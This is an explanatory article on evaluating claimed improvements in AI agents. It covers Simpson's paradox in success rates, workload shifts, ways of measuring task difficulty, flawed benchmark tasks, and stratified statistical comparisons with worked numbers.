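# Case-mix and difficulty-stratified evaluation of claimed improvements in AI agents

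## How an average can rise when the agent has not improved

Case-mix adjustment methods are statistical methods for comparing the results of two service providers, or of one provider at two dates, when the cases differ in difficulty. Demographers, epidemiologists and health insurers have used them for decades. A surgical ward that accepts the sickest patients will usually have a higher death rate than one that turns them away, so a ranking by raw death rates may put better surgeons below worse ones. *Classification and estimation of case-mix adjusted performance indices for binary outcomes* (Doretti and Montanari, 2024) defines a provider's case mix as the makeup of its users in terms of the personal features that influence the outcome. It adds that unadjusted comparisons would tempt hospital managers to avoid the most serious cases.

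AI agents raise the same problem. An agent is a language model plus the software (the scaffold) that lets it use tools and act over many steps. A case, or task, is one piece of work that an agent is given and then scored on, such as fixing a bug or settling a refund. The case mix is the shares of easy, medium and hard cases in the agent's workload. A stratum is a group of cases of similar difficulty, which an evaluator compares only with one another. The success rate is the share of attempted cases that the agent solves. If a published success rate that combines all the strata goes up, the agent may have improved or its cases may have become easier, and nobody can tell which from that rate alone.

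### Two months of one agent

Suppose an invented agent receives 1,000 cases in each of two months, and someone sorts them by difficulty before the agent starts.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1, cases | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Month 1, solved | 450 (90%) | 180 (60%) | 40 (20%) | 670 (67.0%) |
| Month 2, cases | 700 | 220 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Month 2, solved | 637 (91%) | 132 (60%) | 12 (15%) | 781 (78.1%) |
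| Month 2, weaker variant, solved | 623 (89%) | 121 (55%) | 12 (15%) | 756 (75.6%) |

The overall rate rose by 11.1 points in month 2, but the agent gained only one point on easy cases, stayed the same on medium cases, and fell from 20% to 15% on hard ones. The case mix changed more, with 200 more easy cases and 120 fewer hard ones. At its month-1 rates, the agent would have reached 77.8% on the month-2 cases.

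In the weaker variant, on the last line of the table, the agent does worse in every stratum than it did in month 1. It solves 89% of easy cases instead of 90%, 55% of medium cases instead of 60%, and 15% of hard cases instead of 20%. Its overall rate still rises from 67.0% to 75.6%.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, although Karl Pearson and George Yule had pointed it out around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. In early data, the death rate among cases was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. This was possible only because the age mix of the cases differed between the two countries.

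Simpson himself did not consider this a paradox, according to *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025); the label came with its rediscovery in the 1970s. There is no contradiction to resolve. An overall success rate is a weighted average, in which each stratum's rate counts in proportion to that stratum's share of the cases:

Month 1: 0.50 × 90 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.20 × 20 = 67.0

Month 2, weaker variant: 0.70 × 89 + 0.22 × 55 + 0.08 × 15 = 75.6

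All three rates fell between the first line and the second. The average still rose because a good deal of its weight moved from hard cases, where the agent solves at most one in five, to easy cases, where it solves about nine in ten.

*When Numbers Mislead Us* also has a geometric version that applies to the two months. Each stratum is an arrow that runs right by its number of cases and up by its number of successes, so its slope is the success rate. When the three arrows are laid end to end, the slope from start to finish is the overall rate. In the weaker month 2, every arrow is flatter than in month 1. But the steep arrow for easy cases now runs 700 cases to the right instead of 500, and the nearly flat arrow for hard cases runs 80 instead of 200, so the chain ends higher.

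The reversal is not due to chance, because multiplying every count in the table by a thousand would leave the percentages unchanged. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the corresponding point that more attempts at a benchmark (a fixed collection of test tasks) cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Chance does affect the rates within each stratum. The five-point drop on hard cases rests on 12 successes in 80. With so few cases, that drop is about one standard error, so the agent may well be no worse at hard cases than it was.

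The reversal cannot occur if the two mixes are equal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states as a theorem. With unequal mixes, an overall rate can fall anywhere between the lowest and highest stratum rates, so an agent with the month-1 rates could score anywhere from 20% to 90%, depending on what people send it. One month is certain to rank above the other, whatever the mix in each month, only if its lowest stratum rate exceeds the other's highest, which will rarely be true of real agents.

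Full reversals may be uncommon. The encyclopedia cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) that put their probability at no more than about 3%, but it cautions that the value of this estimate depends on whether the sampling assumptions are sensible. Those assumptions are doubtful for agents, because users and companies deliberately choose which work to give them. A milder and more frequent distortion is what the encyclopedia calls the amalgamation paradox, in which the total changes by more than any of its parts. This should concern readers of a product announcement more than a full reversal. In the original month 2, for example, the overall figure rose by 11.1 points, although no stratum rose by more than one point.

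### Averages of time

The same shift in case mix also lowers the average time per case. Suppose that in both months the agent needs 5 minutes for an easy case, 20 for a medium one and 60 for a hard one. Month 1 then takes 2,500 + 6,000 + 12,000 = 20,500 minutes, or 20.5 per case. Month 2 takes 3,500 + 4,400 + 4,800 = 12,700 minutes, or 12.7 per case. The mean falls by 38% even though the agent is no faster at any kind of case. If the agent had taken 20% longer on every kind of case in month 2, the mean would still have fallen, to 15.2 minutes.

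Time is, if anything, the more misleading of the two measures, because a hard case can take many times as long as an easy one. In month 1, hard cases make up a fifth of the workload but take 59% of the minutes, so removing some of them lowers the mean time considerably.

### How a workload shifts

This matters because workloads differ between agents and can change over time. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers merge or reject) from five coding agents. Maintainers accepted 84.0% of routine chores, 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. That 29-point spread is wider than the differences between agents within most task types. The mix of tasks also differed between agents, with new features making up 52.5% of the pull requests from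 Claude Code and 29.2% of those from GitHub Copilot. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also reports higher acceptance for documentation and maintenance work than for functional changes. Task type and acceptance are only rough proxies for difficulty and success, respectively. Pinna and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may hold documentation to a looser standard.

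Users cause much of the shift in the mix of tasks, because they decide what to ask for. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) studied records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. In traffic from software that calls Claude directly, the success rate was around 60% on tasks that would take a person under an hour and roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. They warn that if users avoid tasks they expect to fail, the observed rate will overstate the model's success across all the tasks users might have brought. A success rate can therefore rise because users have learned to avoid those tasks, even if the model has not improved.

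Existing users can change the mix of tasks even when no new users join. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that the share of work-related messages had fallen, until more than 70% of consumer messages were unrelated to work. They attribute the decline mainly to changing habits within each cohort of users rather than to the make-up of new cohorts.

New users do seem to have changed the mix of work on Claude.ai. Anthropic (2026) compared conversations on the website in November 2025 and February 2026. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic points to an influx of casual users and to students being on winter break, and notes that coding work was moving from the website to its API. The estimated time a person would need for the average task fell by about two minutes. Anthropic also released two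 new models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, between the first sample and the end of the second. Comparing Claude's raw success rates in the two samples would therefore mix the effect of better models with the effect of different work.

The same Anthropic report illustrates how much a raw gap can shrink on closer comparison. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. When Anthropic compared the two groups within the same narrowly defined tasks, the gap was closer to 3 points, and with further controls for model, country and type of use, it was about 4. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so these figures should be treated with some caution.

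A router, which is software that decides which model receives a request, can have the same effect as users' own choices if a company sets it to send difficult work to a stronger and more expensive system. Some people already do this by hand. Anthropic found that Claude.ai users with paid accounts chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. If a router had diverted 150 of the 200 hard cases in month 1, the original agent would have solved 640 of the remaining 850, or 75.3% instead of 67.0%, with no change in its ability. If the receiving system had started with the same workload and stratum rates as the original agent, the 150 extra hard cases would have lowered its average from 67.0% to 60.9%.

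An agent may also refuse a case or escalate it to a human. If the evaluator then leaves the case out of the count, the average changes just as it would if a router had diverted the case.

Finally, the analyst may filter the records. Pinna and colleagues began with 33,596 pull requests and kept the 7,156 that were closed, had a suitable licence and had at least one review or comment from someone other than the creator. These criteria are reasonable, but others can give different results. GitHub Copilot's acceptance rate is 68.0% in their data and 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*. The selection of records and the method of averaging may both contribute to this gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, reports success rates only for tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. If unclear outcomes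 are more common among hard tasks, which seems likely, the remaining tasks are easier than the full set.

### Shifts that hide a gain

If the order of the months in the table is reversed, so that the weaker month 2 comes first, the agent improves in every stratum, by one point on easy cases and five on each of the others, but its overall rate falls from 75.6% to 67.0%. A team that watched only the overall rate might withdraw the better version.

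Appel and colleagues say that more capable models need not show any improvement in their usage data, because people may give harder work to an agent they have come to trust. OpenAI reports that its researchers delegated higher-level and longer tasks to agents as 2026 went on.

Pinna and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for pull requests from Devin, Cognition AI's coding agent, rose from about 60% to about 80% over 32 active weeks. Over the same period, new features grew by 9.8 percentage points as a share of those pull requests. Maintainers accept new features less often than most other work, so they suggest that the rise may understate the real gain. The understatement is probably small, because even if new features had displaced only documentation, the average acceptance rates in the dataset imply that the shift would have lowered Devin's rate by only about 1.6 points. Pinna and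 colleagues also cannot tell whether Devin changed, its users learned to handle it, or the projects differed.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found a more serious case in an experiment with software developers. The developers listed tasks they meant to work on, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. The tasks on which AI would have saved the most time were therefore missing from the experiment, and random assignment could not correct for this because it balances only the tasks that people submit. METR estimated a time saving of 18% for developers who had taken part in an earlier study and 4% for new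 recruits, but both margins of error included zero. It believes the true effect is probably larger.

The developers were avoiding tedious work, not trying to spoil the experiment. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made them choosier. The workload can therefore shift even when everyone acts in good faith.

### What a claim of improvement may mean

"The agent has improved" can answer several different questions, and the data that settle one may be useless for another.

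Someone choosing between two versions of an agent mostly wants to know whether the new one does better on the same cases. To find out, the evaluator must run both versions on an identical set of cases, score them by the same rules, and keep the result for each case. Monthly logs rarely allow this comparison because the cases from month 1 do not recur in month 2. METR lists fixed tasks, done with or without AI, among its possible replacements for the design that failed. However, a fixed set may become less representative of the work people bring.

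An agent can improve on a fixed set of cases by failing fewer easy ones, without getting better at hard ones. To tell whether it has become better at hard cases, the evaluator needs successes and attempts for each stratum, a measure of difficulty that does not depend on whether the agent succeeded, and enough hard cases to distinguish a change from luck (the 80 in month 2 are too few). OpenAI's claim is of this type. It sorted tasks by the time a person would need and reports that success rates generally rose across several of these groups from January to July 2026. This is much better evidence than a single average, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention, so the agent did not achieve all of those successes alone.

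A business may care more about whether the agent has become more useful across all the cases that arrive. To measure this, evaluators need a log of every case and its eventual outcome, including cases that the agent refused, a router diverted or a user abandoned. They can then calculate coverage, the share of arriving cases that the agent attempts. It would also help to know what a success is worth and what a failure costs, because two hundred extra easy successes may be worth less than ten hard ones.

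The totals are enough to support the weakest claim, that the month was better. In the original month 2, the agent left 219 cases unsolved instead of 330, so the people who handle its failures had a third fewer cases. That is a real benefit, whatever caused it. But cutting staff because of it would be a mistake. If the month-1 mix returned, the agent would solve 66.5% of the cases at its month-2 rates, slightly fewer than it did in month 1.

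## Measuring how hard a task is

The comparison of the two months assumed that someone had sorted the 1,000 cases by difficulty before the agent started. Real cases rarely come with a difficulty label, so evaluators have to make one. They have used the time a person needs to do the task, expert judgement, the results of earlier agents, a language model's reading of the finished transcript, and the wording of the task.

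To distinguish a better agent from an easier workload, the evaluator must fix the difficulty measure before anyone knows the outcome, because a person who has just watched an agent fail is likely to call the case hard. The measure must not depend on the agent under test, and the evaluator must apply it identically in both periods. Even a small drift in labeling can distort the comparison. Suppose the people who label month 2 are slightly quicker to call a case hard and move 40 of its 220 medium cases into the hard group. The agent solves 60% of those 40, which raises its success rate on "hard" cases from 15% to 30% (36 of 120). Compared with 20% in month 1, that looks like a large gain on difficult work.

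| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | What it can confuse with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | Timed attempts by people, or their estimates | Minutes or hours | The length of the work, and the background of the people timed |
| Expert labels | A specialist's judgement, or a checklist of task features | A grade, or a list of features | What people, rather than agents, find hard |
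| Pass rates of earlier agents | Repeated runs by other agents | The share of runs that succeed | Luck, broken tests and memorised answers |
| A model's rating of the transcript | The record of the request and the agent's work | Estimated human minutes, or a grade | The agent's own struggles |
| Prediction from the task text | The task description, before any run | A predicted score or rank | The phrasing habits of one benchmark |

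### Human completion time

Human completion time is expressed in familiar units and doesn't depend on how any agent performs. METR uses it to define an agent's time horizon, the length of task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The Anthropic and OpenAI success rates in the previous section were also grouped by the time a person would need for each task.

A task's human time depends on whom the evaluator times. According to *BRIDGE* (2026), METR's analysis used human times for 170 tasks, from annotators who knew the field but had no context for the particular task. Someone who works on the same code every day would presumably be faster. *BRIDGE* proposes inferring human time from models' performance instead of running new timing studies. This is cheaper, but the measure is no longer independent of agents, which was the appeal of human time.

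Human completion times can understate a task's difficulty when they leave out failed attempts. *Think Fast* (2026) collected 733 human attempts at problems and took its timings from the 495 that were correct. This rule is sensible because the time someone takes to reach a wrong answer is hard to interpret. But if two people finish a task in 40 minutes and a third gives up after three hours, the recorded time is 40 minutes. The rule probably understates the hardest tasks most, and it gives no time for a task that nobody solves.

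*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks such as filing an expense claim across several applications, compares how long tasks take people with how hard they are for agents. Two annotators timed each task. The benchmark 
counts a task as hard for agents if five models averaged less than 0.3 of the available marks, and easy if they averaged more than 0.7. Of the tasks that take a person over two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of those that take between 30 minutes and two hours and 44.4% of shorter ones. Longer tasks were therefore harder on the whole, but only 11.1% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for agents.

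The creators attribute this mismatch to perception and timing. A person closes a moving pop-up window without thinking, while an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the button used to be. The 11.1% is weak evidence by itself, because the creators deliberately included features that trouble agents and the group of short tasks may be very small. The shares for that group are all multiples of one ninth, so it may contain as few as nine tasks.

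Human time may be a better guide to how much an agent has to do than to whether it succeeds. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the number of steps that agents took rose with human time more regularly than their failures did. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports a similar result for 84 tasks in text-only terminal programs. Agents generated more text while reasoning about tasks that took people longer (a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). Human and agent success rates on the same tasks had a correlation of only 0.35, with a margin of error that just included zero. Agents did well on five tasks that most people failed, and badly on six that most people completed.

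*AppSci-Bench* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite, with a correlation of about 0.81 between human and agent scores. But its human participants could use a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agent. Some of the correlation may come from the model's strengths and weaknesses affecting both sets of scores.

These mismatches matter for case mix because the types of task within a time group can change. If the under-30-minutes group in month 2 contains more file-editing tasks and fewer that involve moving windows, the agent's success rate on "short" tasks will rise even if the agent hasn't improved. Other tasks are slow for people but much faster with AI, such as the work that the developer in METR's experiment set aside, which would take twenty hours by hand and two with AI. Evaluators who group cases by human time should also record the type of task.

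### Expert labels

An expert can rate a task's difficulty in a minute or two without doing the task. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline for people who write tests for agents, accepts what a human expert finds hard as a reasonable starting point for judging difficulty. But it warns that an agent can get completely stuck on an interactive text interface that people find straightforward.

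According to the guideline, the threshold for calling a task difficult rises as agents improve. An expert who has grown used to better agents may rate a case as medium in July that she would have rated as hard in January. The evaluator can prevent this by having the same experts label the cases from both months together, in random order, without seeing dates or outcomes.

An evaluator can also ask experts which features a task has, instead of how hard it is overall. In *LiveClawBench*, Long, Du and colleagues (2026) built 134 cases for personal-assistant agents across ten domains, such as email, and tagged each with up to six sources of complexity. These include needing several services at once, starting from corrupted data, inferring what the user wants, and checking the result after something has changed midway. They estimated how much of the variation in each model's scores came from the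 domain and how much from the complexity tags.

| Models | Share explained by domain | Share explained by complexity | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 9.6% | 18.6% | 71.8% |
| Middle six | 12.9% | 21.1% | 66.0% |
| Bottom six | 17.7% | 16.1% | 66.2% |

For the stronger models, a label such as "email" is therefore a poor proxy for difficulty. One email case may need a simple draft, while another may need facts from a calendar and a damaged inbox. For the weakest models, domain explained slightly more than complexity did, which Long and colleagues attribute to gaps in basic competence. The domain shares may also be inflated. Ten domain labels assigned at random to 134 cases would be expected to explain about 7% of the variation in an ordinary regression, so the 9.6% may be mostly chance unless the calculation corrected for this.

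The average score also fell with the number of tags, from 0.83 for cases with no tags to 0.62 for cases with two among the top models, and from 0.61 to 0.43 among the bottom ones. An evaluator could count such features before any run and stratify cases by the count. However, domain and complexity together left at least about two thirds of the variation unexplained, so cases within each stratum would still differ considerably.

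### Pass rates of earlier agents

It seems natural to measure how hard a case is for agents by running several earlier agents on it and taking the share of runs that succeed. This measure captures difficulties that are not reflected in how long a person takes, such as a moving pop-up.

One drawback of difficulty labels based on model performance is that they become outdated. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple statistical readouts of a model's internal activity, on 60 language models to recover difficulty labels for mathematics and coding problems. The probes recovered human labels much better than labels based on model performance. As the researchers trained one small mathematics model further, the probe for human labels improved and the probe for performance-based labels got worse. They conclude that performance-based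 labels become less reliable as models improve. This is modest evidence for evaluating agents, because the study concerns self-contained problems and the result from further training comes from a single small model.

The more serious danger is circularity, which arises if an evaluator calls a case hard because the agent failed it last time. In month 1 the agent failed 330 cases (50 easy, 120 medium and 160 hard). If the unchanged agent tried them again with the same chances of success as before, it should solve about 149 of them (45 easy, 72 medium and 32 hard), raising its success rate on "hard" cases from zero to 45%.

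Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The failed group contains both hard cases and cases on which the agent was unlucky, and the bad luck does not carry over. The success rate on the 670 cases that the agent solved in month 1 would instead fall from 100% to about 78%.

The example exaggerates the effect, because it gives every case in a stratum the same chance of success. Results from Long and colleagues, who ran each model three times on every case, allow a more realistic estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 67.9% of the cases at least once but only 32.8% all three times, so it solved 47 of the 134 cases in some runs but not others. If an evaluator labelled the cases with one of those runs and scored the model on another, about 16 cases would change from failure to success, and about as many would change from success to failure. The model's success rate on "hard" cases would rise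 from zero to between 21% and 27%.

When hard cases are defined by an agent's failures, the choice of agent determines which one the comparison favors. If "hard" means that the old agent failed, the new agent looks better than it is. If it means that the new agent failed, the new agent scores zero on hard cases by definition, and the old one looks better. If each month's hard cases are the ones that month's agent failed, both agents score zero on hard cases and 100% on the rest, so any real improvement appears only as an easier workload.

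Scoring the old agent on fresh runs removes the luck, but that agent's particular weaknesses still affect which cases count as hard. Long and colleagues grouped their cases by DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score. Cases above 0.7 were easy (69 cases), those at 0.3 or below were hard (19), and the rest were medium (46). DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also one of the 17 models they rank. If the difficulty labels and the ranking come from the same runs, it cannot average above 30 out of 100 on the hard cases, a limit no other model has. The labels affect comparisons within the three groups but not the overall ranking.

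A safer difficulty label would come from running each task with several earlier agents that are not in the comparison, with their versions and settings frozen. This works for a benchmark, but it is often impossible in a live workload, where a task such as settling a refund can't be repeated once the company has paid it.

### Hard cases that are broken

Pass rates also cannot show why no agent solves a task, even with more runs. The task may be very difficult, or its test may reject correct answers.

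OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how common the second kind can be. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs, which experts had already screened for faulty tasks. A model solves one by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Another team then checked every flaw the engineers reported.

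They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. One problem's tests, for example, import a function by a name that the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other defects.

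If an evaluator had used those 138 problems as a hard stratum, only 56 of the tasks in it would have been sound. An agent that solved half of the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones would score 20%. A better version that solved three quarters of the sound tasks would score 30%, so a gain of 25 points on the sound tasks would show up as a gain of 10 points on the stratum.

Memorised solutions distort the stratum in the other direction. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model mentioned the release that introduced it in its reasoning. OpenAI also got its own models and those from Anthropic and Google to reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. If all 31 tasks were among the 138 "hard" problems, they would add 22 percentage points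 to the success rate on that group.

The 59.4% figure covers only problems that OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI reports no similar review of the other 362. Stratifying by pass rate creates the same problem, because selecting on failure concentrates broken tasks in the hard group. Before comparing two agents, an evaluator should have people check that group and remove flawed tasks from both agents' results.

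A newer benchmark still needs such checks. In the same article, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the news aggregator NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found breaking flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

### A model's rating of the transcript

Timing people or hiring experts for every case in a large live workload is too expensive, so companies have turned to language models to estimate difficulty. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026, *The Shift to Agentic AI*) studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They had a small model, GPT-5 mini, read each conversation and estimate how many minutes an experienced person would need to do the work without AI. They told it to count only hands-on work and ignore waiting, builds and the agent's running time.

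To check the estimates, they applied the same method to 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimated minutes correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. So the model's estimates can separate simple programming problems from complicated ones. However, Codeforces problems are self-contained statements, without the record of an agent's actions that a Codex transcript includes.

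Because of that difference, the agent being tested can affect how hard the task appears. If an agent searches twenty files before it finds a bug, the transcript may make the task look long. A better agent that goes straight to the bug leaves a short transcript, which may make the same task look easy. Instructions to ignore running time should reduce this effect, but the Codeforces check cannot show whether they remove it, because those problems come without agent transcripts.

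Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual users who sent at least one request rated at more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Users may well have become more ambitious. Part of the rise could also come from agents doing more work per request, which may raise the rater's estimate, or from users sending more requests, which gives each user more chances to cross the threshold.

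An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by showing the rater only the user's request and the materials available at the start. The same model version should rate the tasks from both months in one batch.

Using several models as raters adds only limited protection against error. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' difficulty ratings of exam questions with the difficulty students experienced. The rank correlation was 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for the newer GPT-5, and the models agreed with one another more than with the students. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right about what people find hard. The comparison does not show whether the models' shared ratings are closer to what agents find hard.

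### Prediction from the task text

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tested how much an evaluator can learn about a task's difficulty before any agent has tried it. (A rollout is one full run of an agent on a task.) They gathered results for 5,230 tasks and 497 agent configurations from 17 benchmarks in coding, mathematics, web navigation, cybersecurity and other fields. They estimated each task's difficulty from the agents' successes and failures using the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. They rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark to a common scale, so that knowing which benchmarks are hard would not help a predictor.

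The inputs came from the task description. Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out some reasoning about each task without running the task, then measured smaller models' entropy, or how uncertain they were about each successive word of that reasoning. The full predictor combined the entropy of five models with their disagreements, an embedding (a numerical summary of the reasoning's meaning), and features of the task and benchmark. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and estimated difficulty.

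| Features used | New tasks from known benchmarks | Tasks from an unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy, one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

These predictions are weak. In a separate test with a slightly different set-up, the full predictor correctly ordered two tasks from the same benchmark by difficulty 68% of the time, or 60% for an unseen benchmark, compared with 50% by chance. A random forest, which is a more flexible statistical method, raised the correlation on known benchmarks to 0.475 but lowered it to 0.130 on unseen ones, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to the known benchmarks.

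The drop on unseen benchmarks is a problem for anyone who wants to correct for a changing workload. A company with a long record of similar cases is in a situation like the first column. The correction matters most when customers begin to send a new kind of work, but the company's situation is then closer to the second column.

However, this method can meet all the requirements at the start of this section if the evaluator freezes the predictor and leaves the agents under test out of its training data. It also takes much less computation than running each task repeatedly. Krsteski and Meyer's method needs about 4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for 100 tasks, compared with the roughly 100 million they estimate for measuring difficulty with ten runs per task.

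### Why a constant guess can score well

Earlier work on predicting difficulty, including *Agent psychometrics* (2026), judged its predictions by a statistic called AUC. Here AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failed one. The score is the agent's ability, θ, minus the task's predicted difficulty, b:

AUC = P(θ of the successful agent − b of its task > θ of the failed agent − b of its task)

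If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the two values of b cancel, leaving only the probability that the successful attempt came from the stronger agent. Suppose one agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and another solves 40 of the same 100. The stronger agent then has two thirds of the successes, and the weaker one has three quarters of the failures. A randomly chosen success and failure are therefore in the right order half the time and in the wrong order one time in twelve. The remaining pairs come from the same agent and are ties, which count as half. The AUC is 0.71, although the predictor contains no information about any task.

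Krsteski and Meyer found almost the same figure in their data. A constant guess gave an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised the AUC to 0.806, although this cannot distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Their difficulty estimates, fitted to the same outcomes, reached 0.937. A difficulty measure's AUC of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a constant guess would score on the same data and how well the measure ranks tasks within a benchmark.

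### Using the errors to find faulty tasks

Krsteski and Meyer also suggest subtracting a task's predicted difficulty from its observed difficulty once agents have run it. A large positive difference, or residual, means the task was harder than predicted from its description, perhaps because its tests are broken. A negative residual means it was easier, perhaps because the agents had seen the answer.

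They tried this on two problems from the SWE-bench Verified audit, and the residual (observed minus predicted difficulty) had the expected sign for both. The first problem's description was missing information. Its observed difficulty was 1.46 standard deviations above the benchmark's average and its predicted difficulty was 0.05, so its residual was +1.41. The second problem, whose fix GPT-5.2 could recite, had an observed difficulty of −0.51 and the same predicted difficulty, so its residual was −0.56.

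This is weak support because the two predictions were identical. The observed difficulty alone decided the signs of the residuals, and a plain list of success rates (9% and 72%) would have separated the problems just as well. With a predictor this weak, most large residuals will probably come from prediction errors rather than faulty tasks. Residuals could still help people decide which tasks to inspect first.

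A single task can also have both faults. In the first of the two problems, the description left out the "edit_only" parameter, so most agents failed, but GPT-5.2 solved it with knowledge of the release. The task's residual, calculated over all the agents, shows that it was unexpectedly hard but doesn't show that one of them already knew the answer.

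## Comparing success rates within difficulty groups

Each case gets a difficulty label before anyone sees the outcomes. The evaluator then counts attempts and successes in each difficulty group for both periods, and calculates the difference in success rate between the periods with a margin of error. Finally, the evaluator tests whether these differences vary between groups by more than chance would produce.

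### Intervals on the two months

If an agent has success rates p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ cases, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference. For the hard cases in the two-month example, the standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/80), or 4.9 percentage points.

| Stratum | Month 1 | Month 2 | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
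|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 of 500 (90%) | 637 of 700 (91%) | +1 | −2.4 to +4.4 |
| Medium | 180 of 300 (60%) | 132 of 220 (60%) | 0 | −8.5 to +8.5 |
| Hard | 40 of 200 (20%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | −5 | −14.6 to +4.6 |

The interval for hard cases includes both a severe drop and a useful gain, so these data don't establish whether the agent got better or worse on them. Reporting "no significant change on hard cases" would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that the agent was just as good as before. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in the success rate from 20% to 15%, the evaluator would need about 900 hard cases in each month. If hard cases stayed at 8% of the workload, that would require more than 11,000 cases a month in total.

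Before claiming that the agent got better at easy cases and worse at hard ones, the evaluator has to test directly whether the differences in the table vary between strata by more than chance would explain. A standard test, Cochran's Q, averages the three differences, giving more weight to the precise ones, then adds up the squared distances from that average, with each distance measured in standard errors. Here Q is 1.3, which is well within the range expected from chance, since with three strata chance alone would push Q above 6.0 only one time in twenty.

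### Pooling the strata

Three intervals are awkward to report, and each uses only part of the data. If the change is similar in every stratum, the evaluator can combine them. The best-known way is the pooled odds ratio that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959. (Standardisation, the subject of the next section, combines them differently.)

The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, so a 90% success rate means odds of 9 and a 20% rate means odds of 0.25. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio compares the odds in the two months inside each stratum and then pools the comparisons:

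Σ (month 2 solved × month 1 failed ÷ N) ÷ Σ (month 2 failed × month 1 solved ÷ N)

N is the number of cases in the stratum over both months, and Σ means a sum over the strata. The easy cases add 637 × 50 ÷ 1,200 = 26.5 to the numerator and 63 × 450 ÷ 1,200 = 23.6 to the denominator. Medium cases add 30.5 to each, and hard cases add 6.9 and 9.7. The stratified odds ratio is 63.9 ÷ 63.8 = 1.00, with a 95% interval of 0.78 to 1.28. The unstratified totals give an odds ratio of 1.76, so the apparent improvement disappears when cases of similar difficulty are compared.

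In the weaker variant of month 2, the agent did worse in every stratum, yet the unstratified odds ratio is still 1.53. The pooled ratio of 0.83 is in the correct direction, but its interval (0.65 to 1.06) is too wide to confirm a decline.

A serious weakness of pooling is that a gain in one stratum can hide a loss in another, as the original month 2 also illustrates. Suppose the agent had received ten times as many cases in both months and solved the same percentages. The pooled ratio would still be 1.00, with a narrow interval of 0.93 to 1.08, and a reader would conclude that nothing had changed. But the interval for hard cases would run from −8.0 to −2.0 points, so the agent would clearly have got worse at them, with a small gain on easy cases cancelling the loss. Q would be about 13, far above the threshold of 6.0. An evaluator should therefore run the Q test before pooling, and publish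 the stratum results whatever its result, because with small numbers the test will often miss real differences.

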